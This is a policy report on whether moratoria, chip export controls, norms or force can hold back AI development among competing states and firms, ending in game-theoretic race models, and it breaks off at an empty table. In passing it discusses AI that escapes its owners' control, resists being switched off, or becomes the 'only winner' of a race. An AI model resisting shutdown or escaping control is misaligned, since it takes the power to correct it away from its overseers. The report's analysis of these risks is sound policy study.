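# Can prevention hold back AI development when many states and firms compete?

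## What prevention would mean, and who would have to be held back

A preventive strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) reduces danger mainly by stopping or delaying a capability, rather than by making it safe or defending against it. The capability that worries people most is superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's systems possible, estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years. Nicolas Miailhe repeats this estimate in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* and adds that scientists still disagree about the scale of the risk.

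The two alternatives to prevention, making AI safe and defending society against it, require less of other people. Making AI safe is mostly engineering. Developers train a model to pursue the goals they intend, test it for dangerous behaviour, and keep the ability to monitor it and switch it off. A firm can do this alone, but that doesn't protect anyone from a rival's careless model. Defending society means preparing on the assumption that somebody will build a dangerous system anyway. In November 2026 the American developer OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved security customers. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If defenders find such flaws first, they can repair them before attackers use them.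 Defence works against attackers from any country, but some attacks, such as the release of a new pathogen, might spread faster than anyone can respond.

In practice people mix the three. Miailhe, for example, wants a slowdown because it would give time to build checks against covert development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and a shared system for monitoring incidents. As a rough test, a plan is preventive if it would be of little further use were the capability to arrive on schedule anyway.

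### Four ways to prevent

Anyone who wants to prevent a capability can persuade people not to build it, forbid them from building it, deny them what they need to build it, or destroy what they have.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace it. Leicht and Singer (2026) describe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* how far this was from an actual slowdown. Such appeals restrain only the people they persuade, and Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. A more ambitious kind of persuasion aims to change technological culture, the shared beliefs, rewards and prestige that determine what engineers, funders and officials think is proper to build. When one engineer quits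 on principle, a colleague will take the job, but fewer people will want it if the culture changes.

Laws and treaties also bind those who have not been persuaded. The usual proposal is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined activity, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Defining the activity is hard. Existing laws rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York. These laws impose duties for models above the threshold but do not ban them, though a moratorium could use the same thresholds. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that, so 100,000 of them would need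 about a month to reach 10^26.

A limit on compute is only one option. Leicht lists others: a limit on what models can do, or a rule about how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Whatever the limit, the parties need a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Amodei proposed independent evaluators who would work inside the companies with access to internal models and logs. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

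A state can deny a competitor the inputs for AI development without the competitor's agreement. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it extended the restrictions to rented computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests videos or products, and it does not yet cover Chinese firms that rent inside the United States.

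The remaining options are sabotage and force. A government could corrupt a rival's training run through a cyberattack, cut the power to a data centre, or bomb it. It would need to know where the data centre is and be ready for retaliation. Even then, the engineers who built the data centre could usually build another.

### Three standards of success

Much of the quarrel over whether prevention works comes from people who have different finishing lines in mind.

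The modest aim is to gain months or years. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, measures the American rental rule by how long it delays Chinese firms. If they reach in June a level of computing power that they would otherwise have had in March, the rule has gained three months. A tactical delay is a measure that postpones a capability without changing rivals' wish to obtain it or their eventual ability to do so. Such a delay is temporary by definition, so its being temporary is a weak criticism, and its value depends on whether anyone does something useful with the extra time.

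Holding back AI development until stated safety conditions are met is much harder. Suppose the condition is that independent testers can show a model will not resist being switched off. Nobody knows how long the necessary research will take, so a measure that delays development by two years may expire before the researchers finish. Somebody also needs the authority to declare the condition met, and companies with billions of dollars at stake will press for a lenient interpretation.

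Holding back a capability indefinitely requires lasting restraint, meaning that actors who could build it keep choosing not to, or others reliably stop them. A single success by one actor would end it. The rental rule could do everything its designers hope for and still contribute nothing to lasting restraint, because it gives Chinese firms no reason to want the capability less and might even give them a reason to want it more.

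### The developers and the states behind them

A frontier developer is a firm or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026, those in the United States include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner and sells its own AI products. Some of these companies have financial ties. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* puts Google's stake in Anthropic at about 13.7 percent and Amazon's at about 14.7 percent. They still compete hard. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi-language Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks.

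The leading AI model changes often. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Fable scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese developers trail by some months, but there are many of them. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, specialize in AI, while Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies with AI divisions. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. That group is still growing. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three big companies from other parts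 of the tech industry that have begun developing their own models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Mistral as the user of a planned one-gigawatt campus in France with about 500,000 chips, due in 2028.

Many of the Chinese developers make open-weight models, and Baidu published another in November. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. This matters for prevention because a developer that joins a moratorium can stop training but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

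Governments vary in how much control they have over these companies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI supply firms are headquartered with where production takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection is enough by itself to give a government control. The United States and China have many of both. According to *The Great AI Game*, an analysis by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, no other state can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the supply chain, however much it spends.

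A world is multipolar when several independent states or firms are able, or nearly able, to build the most capable AI. Prevention is harder in such a world partly because each additional developer that could reach the frontier must either agree to halt or be stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping to a halt in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95³, or about 86 percent, with three developers, 60 percent with ten, and 21 percent with thirty. The real odds would differ because developers watch one another. One defection makes the next more likely, and visible compliance may encourage the rest to comply. Developers also differ in importance, and a start-up with a few hundred chips matters far less than Google does.

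### Chips, people and published methods

To train a frontier model, a developer needs chips, people who know how to use them, and methods. Anyone trying to prevent AI development would look at chips first, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that chips designed by Nvidia account for over 60 percent of total computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

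Frontier developers also need chips in quantities that are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, reports that the largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and used as much electricity as 250,000 households. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. A government that wanted to limit training could therefore do so through the companies that own the chips. However, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025.

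Trained people are scarce too, but harder to control. A government can restrict visas or forbid its citizens to work for a foreign laboratory. Engineers who leave anyway take their knowledge with them, such as how to fix a training run that keeps failing, and much of it is not in any paper.

Published methods are the hardest to control, since nobody can unpublish them. They contribute to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Under a treaty with a fixed FLOP limit, a training run well below the limit may therefore produce a more capable model next year than a run of the same size would this year. Developers can also learn from a rival's product by training their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The main reason to focus on chips is therefore that the other two inputs are worse targets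 for control.

### Who has the computing power

In the column, Miailhe attributes about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power to the United States, 15 percent to China and some 5 percent to the European Union, without naming a source. The figures probably come from *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a US Federal Reserve note based on Epoch AI's data, since they closely match its 74, 14 and 4.8 percent. Haag's figures cover only the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI could find up to July 2025, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and Haag calls the Chinese data unreliable.

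Newer estimates try to track all the chips. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026, using customs records and production data, that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures. Epoch AI's headline figures cover only these two countries, so this report uses the older figure of 4.8 percent for the European Union.

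| Source | What it counts | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Known AI supercomputers, to July 2025 | 74% | 14% | 4.8% |
| Epoch AI | Chips supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| Epoch AI | Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest firms) | just over 5% | not given |

China's share varies from row to row largely because the counts differ in whether they include smuggled and rented chips. The ownership figure of 5 percent leaves out both. Global AI computing power was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so 5 percent is about one million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips adds 660,000. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China rented more than a third of its computing power abroad, which adds roughly another million. The sum is close to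 the 2.8 million total in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is about 14 percent of the world's supply. The estimates are for slightly different dates, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. By November it had lowered its estimate of the rented portion to about a fifth.

The United States holds most of the computing power on any of these counts, and the United States and China together hold more than four-fifths on Epoch AI's count by location. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of what a frontier developer needs, but in September neither government wanted one. President Trump had signalled that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

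The remaining fifth or so is likely to become more important. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil at almost 24 gigawatts in total, more than the 21 it projects for Europe by 2031. Some of these sites will extend American reach, since American companies are among the intended users of the largest one, in Abu Dhabi. Others may give governments that now have no say in frontier AI the hardware to train their own models.

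## The argument that prevention only delays, and the replies

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still think it pointless to try to stop it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Powerful AI is useful to whoever has it, so somebody will always want it.
- Several states and firms can build it, or soon will be able to.
- Knowledge spreads and costs fall, so more of them can build it each year.
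- No authority stands above them all with the power to stop every one.

So somebody will build it eventually, and every preventive measure is a tactical delay, whatever its supporters call it.

The claim that a worldwide halt will eventually fail depends on how the yearly chance of a breakout changes over time. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that some actor breaks out, the chance that the halt lasts n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half in the fourteenth year and approaches zero. At 1 percent a year, it takes 69 years to fall to half. But if the yearly chance of a breakout shrinks fast enough, the halt may never end. For example, if that chance starts at 5 percent and halves every year, the halt has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on an internet forum, states this condition and predicts that the yearly chance will stay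 level or rise, because computing power is growing and more actors are joining the race. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anything could make the chance of a breakout fall.

### Relinquishment and completion

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that a few people with the right knowledge could do comparable damage with these newer technologies. He saw no workable defense and thought the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted by Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, 2022). Joy knew that somebody would have to check compliance, and he hoped scientists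 would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's critics also disagreed with each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that only a totalitarian state could suppress whole fields of research, and that the work would then go underground, to the least responsible people. His worry is now a standard objection to an AI moratorium. He did accept narrow bans, such as one on machines that could copy themselves in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people take up new technologies, thought Joy had made the technologies he warned about look more unstoppable than they were, because he had left out how society would respond.

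The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability more carefully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His technological completion conjecture, quoted in Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture is about capabilities, so a ban on one design achieves little if another design does the same job. But it sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of two years or two hundred.

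The argument that prevention only delays development is also weaker than a claim researchers often make when a government proposes to cut their funding. They say the cut will change nothing because somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom describes this claim without accepting it, and remarks that researchers hardly ever make it when somebody offers them more money.

### Competition with nobody in charge

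The conjecture doesn't explain why the holdouts would give in. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offered a mechanism in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Any government can refuse a technology, but if the technology makes its adopters richer or better armed, that government will fall behind, and its rivals will conquer it, outgrow it or frighten it into copying them. After enough rounds of this competition, most of the remaining powers are adopters, even if nobody wanted that result. The argument is strongest where military and economic competition is fierce. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for some 250 years, but for most of that time they had little contact with foreign powers.

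Dafoe's mechanism does not fit superintelligence well, because competition favours technologies that help their owners, and a superintelligence that escaped control would ruin its owner along with everyone else. But competition could not eliminate reckless developers, because their failure would also ruin the cautious developers who might otherwise have outcompeted them.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. He asks what would happen if the urn also held a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

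Nick Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show why secrecy and bans might fail. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also realized that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and sooner or later one would publish it, perhaps to prove that the ban was futile. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries instead, but it would probably find the political will only after several cities had been destroyed.

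A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That difficulty, together with treaties, has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. AI is somewhere between the two cases. Frontier developers need huge numbers of chips that few companies can make, but the methods are much closer to Szilard's secret.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that very probably devastate civilization, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every dangerous crime, and they have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy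 civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

Bostrom has little hope for a general policy of giving up new technology. He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete stop would end nearly all invention, which he considers unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. He is more open to holding back particular technologies, and recommends slowing the dangerous ones while speeding up those that protect against them. But he thinks the world would need far stronger policing and global governance to be safe from any "black ball", a technology that by default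 destroys the civilization that invents it.

The urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. Funders and researchers choose what to pursue, and often have some idea of what they will find. Grace, Maas and their opponents disagree about whether funders and researchers could agree to leave one area of technology alone.

### Whether everyone would want it

Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, denies that technologies have an irresistible pull. People never build most of the machines they could build, such as a device that spreads caviar on roads, because the machines would be useless, and nobody has to forbid them. If a superintelligence would probably kill its makers, she argues, it is at least as useless, and the world could avoid it much as people avoid eating sand, which takes correct information about sand but no treaty.

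Grace also lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Other useful technologies were delayed for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

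The penicillin story is poor evidence about AI because nobody is neglecting AI. The slowed technologies are better evidence, but Maas points out in his Verfassungsblog essay that developers have found it easier to give up a technology when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way. That was true of most of the slowed technologies but isn't true of AI, where each new model earns money and gives its developer a reason to build the next. Grace's argument may be right about a superintelligence that kills everyone and still give no firm a reason to cancel its next product, because nobody knows which product will be the dangerous one.

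People also disagree about whether there is a danger at all. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this in a personal capacity, accepts much of Grace's case but raises the problem of an actor who thinks the risk is imaginary. Such an actor will rush ahead whatever the others do, and would not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Good information would help only if this actor believed it.

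Those who do see the danger have less reason to race than the usual talk of an arms race implies. Carlsmith imagines a country that would run a 50 percent risk of extinction by rushing to superintelligence, but a 10 percent risk if both it and its rival held back. If the rival is holding back, the country has a strong selfish reason to do the same. If the rival is rushing, the country may want to rush too, especially if it trusts its own engineers more than the rival's. Grace reaches a similar result with simple payoff tables. In both analyses, a country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so its wish to have the capability is not fixed.

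### How many can build it, and how soon

If today's leading AI developers halted, those behind them would not have to. In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, predicts that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He writes that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

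Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how long a rogue developer that carried on would take to catch up if the leaders stopped. He starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need to make its methods ten times as efficient, which takes a little over three halvings, or about 27 months. With a hundredth of their computing power, it would need between six and seven halvings, or nearly four and a half years. Ho and colleagues' range of uncertainty runs from five to fourteen months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the computing power might take as little as 17 months or as much as 47.

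These figures assume that research continues at the same pace during a halt. Carlsmith expects it to slow down, because fewer people would be working on it and they would have less computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. The parties to an agreement could also lower the limit on computing power each year as methods improve. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He doubts that it could do so for decades, because a government can count another country's data centres far more easily than it can rule out a secret research group. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years in violation of a treaty that had no effective means of verification.

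Grace is more hopeful about the number of people who would have to agree. In 2022 she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. The guess looks worse now that dozens of Chinese developers are competing near the frontier. But computing power remains far more concentrated than talent or ambition, and a government can refuse chips to a developer it cannot persuade.

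### Restraint without a world government

Restraint would be hopeless for the foreseeable future if it required a world government. Grace replies that people coordinate all the time without one. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people think they look good, because it would now seem strange. Few countries have pursued human genetic manipulation, and as far as she knows they never agreed with each other to abstain. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him. Countries with similar fears can pass similar laws independently, and engineers may avoid work that their friends would think disgraceful.

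Such norms work best when one violation does little harm. One man in a frock coat doesn't change how everyone else dresses, and a few gene-edited babies have not ended the general refusal to edit more. But one developer who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint pointless. Norms can reduce the number of people who would try, which lowers the yearly chance of a breakout. They would need to be backed by inspections or force to deal with the few who would still try.

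Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, gave up or never built a technology. They include most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks that we underestimate how often this happens, because weapons that nobody built get less attention than those that arms control failed to stop. Also, when a government drops a project because of its risks, people later assume that the technology could never have worked.

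That warning is fair, but a list of candidates can also mislead in the other direction. Some of the projects were probably unworkable or too expensive, and dropping those is no evidence that a government would give up something it badly wanted. Maas says many of the cases need much more analysis. He also grants that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, such as a single institution in charge of the technology or strong public dislike of it. He concludes that the record should make us somewhat less pessimistic and that restraint is worth keeping as a backup.

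Carlsmith instead separates the problem within a country from the problem between rival states. Within a country, an authority already exists, and he is fairly optimistic that a determined government could stop its own companies. It could require each company to prove to a regulator that its next model was safe, much as aircraft makers must, without revealing its secrets to competitors. Rival states can't fill the regulator's role so easily. If American developers had to explain their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the American government would assume that the methods would reach Beijing. Any secret Chinese project could then use them, and the agreement would expire sooner. This is a particular problem for a moratorium meant to end when AI is safe. A simple ban avoids the problem but provides no way to lift the ban.

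*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes further and argues that pausing is irrational even for a government that greatly fears superintelligence. The government can't know how likely its rival is to cheat in secret, so it should compare the worst regret each choice might bring. If it pauses while the rival secretly wins, it will be subordinate forever. If it cheats and the rival finds out, it faces sanctions or perhaps air strikes, which are much less bad, so the paper concludes that it should cheat.

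The reasoning assumes that the winner keeps control of what it has built. One commenter objected that the AI might be the only winner, and that a pause improves the odds for every country, including one tempted to cheat. If cheating could destroy the cheater and everyone else, the worst regret from cheating is at least as large as the worst regret from pausing, and the rule no longer recommends cheating. The author replied that the verification problem remains, because outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or to cheat. That seems right, but it is a reason to limit the computers themselves.

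The belief that a race is inevitable can also help bring one about, because a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters that governments signal credibly that they would cooperate. Changing these beliefs could prevent a race that neither side wants, though it would not stop a rival who is determined to race.

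### When a temporary delay is worth having

Grace argues that a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right that no halt can last, and she complains that people slide from "not forever" to "not at all". Part of her case is that a year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to spend only a tiny part of them usefully. Politics can also change quickly. Public opinion about the new coronavirus shifted a great deal in February 2020, and a year's delay might give people time to change their minds about AI and ask for more years. A tactical delay could therefore lead to lasting restraint, although nothing guarantees it.

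Even if everyone respects a delay, people will die waiting for medicines that a safe superintelligence might have provided, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen in the meantime. Carlsmith weighs these dangers against the benefit of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and that risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

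Suppose, as an invented example, that building superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year would then lower the risk by two percentage points, the tenth by about 0.77 and the eleventh by about 0.70. Someone who cared only about the survival of people now alive would stop waiting after ten years, while someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait 29 years.

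The answer depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Bostrom (2026), whose model Carlsmith discusses, considers only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average, which gives a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, even the first year of waiting in the example would not quite be worth it. Bostrom concludes that a slowdown of a few years at most would serve the present generation. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is much too high and calls ignoring future people a glaring moral omission. Both agree that the size of the risk matters less than how fast it is falling, which campaigners often overlook. A 99 percent risk that no research can reduce is no reason to wait a few years, though it might be a reason never to build the AI. A rule that AI must stay on hold until somebody proves it safe could also go on doing harm long after the useful research was finished.

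The possible uses of a delay need very different amounts of time. Even a few years would help research on making AI safe, because the easiest discoveries come first. Researchers could achieve a lot in that time if AI systems do much of the work, but the agreement would then have to leave them enough computing power and fairly capable models. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) want to use the time to raise human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve the safety problem. Carlsmith expects that most ways of doing this would take more than a decade, which is longer than he trusts a halt to last. Governments could also use the time to build inspection systems, which would make the next halt easier to keep.

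### When a delay does harm

The effect of a slowdown depends on who slows down. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for about six months to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it stops for longer, somebody else builds the next model. If only careful developers respond to appeals and only law-abiding countries pass laws, the world may get superintelligence at nearly the same time from people who worry about it less. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this drawback, particularly where democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. A worldwide moratorium has the same problem, since the developers most willing to break it are likely to be the ones most willing to cut corners on safety.

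Grace doubts that the careful developers' lead matters as much as they think. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference whether whoever switches it on has good intentions. A lead is valuable only to a developer that could use it to make its AI safe. This seems a strong reply to the claim that a particular company must stay ahead, but a weaker one to the fear that an authoritarian government might control its AI and use it to rule everybody else.

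A delay can also make the arrival of more capable systems more abrupt. If chips and methods keep improving during a ban on training larger models, a developer that resumes training can make a single large advance instead of several smaller ones, and society gets less practice with the systems in between. People in the field call this accumulated potential an "overhang". Halting chip production as well as training would reduce the overhang but would be harder to negotiate.

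The timing of a pause matters for a similar reason. Researchers may learn more about controlling dangerous AI from nearly dangerous systems than from today's. If the world can sustain only one pause of two or three years, it may do better to save it until such systems exist. But if it waits, it risks failing to recognize the right moment, or finding that an AI lead seems too valuable to suspend. Grace thinks such considerations could go either way, and knows of no analysis that settles them.

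Finally, an early or clumsy halt might exhaust political support. If a government stops AI development for two years and nothing visibly improves, voters may conclude that the danger was imaginary, and the next proposal will be harder to pass. Carlsmith therefore prefers a permanent system of checks, which developers must satisfy before each step, to a single long pause after which the race resumes as before.

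### Waiting until one power dominates

Some people accept that a multipolar world cannot hold back AI and conclude that the pause should come later, once one country or coalition is strong enough to enforce it. With no serious rival left, the dominant power could no longer claim that it had to hurry. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in AI while delaying its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested the same year that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Neither was mainly proposing a pause, but Carlsmith notes that the coalition Amodei describes could enforce one.

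A technical argument for this view is that large numbers of AI systems no cleverer than capable humans might be able to inspect data centres and stop secret projects, which is a narrower job than running the world. If so, the dominant power could stop AI development at that level and delay superintelligence for a generation or more.

But somebody has to become dominant first, and the obvious way to do that is to race. Before the pause began, the world would have hurriedly taken many of the risks that the pause is supposed to avoid. A rival that expected to lose would have reason to sabotage the leader or attack while it still could. A large lead also doesn't guarantee that other states will obey. The United States had no equal in 2000, but it could not simply have ordered China, which already had nuclear weapons, to stop a project that China considered vital.

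The winner also seems unlikely to stop developing AI. Its leaders would have gained great wealth and power from AI, their systems would have just won the contest, and any warnings would seem to have been wrong. A promise to pause after victory is easy to make beforehand, and nobody would be left to enforce it. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint include military dominance by one country or coalition, even a democratic one.

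Rivals could enforce prevention together, without one defeating the other. In the proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025), which Carlsmith contrasts with Amodei's, the United States and China would jointly promote a treaty to halt AI progress. The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so they could put heavy pressure on everyone else. Such a coalition would escape the race for supremacy, but it would last only as long as both governments wanted it to, and either could withdraw after a change of leader.

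## Game-theoretic models of racing and of a moratorium

Whether two governments would keep an agreement to halt AI depends on what each expects from breaking it. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, in which one party's best move depends on what the others do. A modeller lists the players and their options, assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. The modeller can then calculate how much a selfish government would have to fear superintelligence to stop, but not how much any government does fear it.

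### A race that somebody always finishes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

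A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, the teams are close in skill and a team can overtake its rivals by dropping a few precautions.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s. This could happen because a laboratory may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and the extra risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when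 the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Below complete safety, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). This chance rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, so it loses less on average by making its own victory more dangerous.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. If every team knows all the capabilities, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. Let s be the leader's safety level and e the enmity between teams. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below s, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e before the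 runner-up prefers to compete for the win. When the gap is small and enmity is high, the leader takes almost no precautions.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
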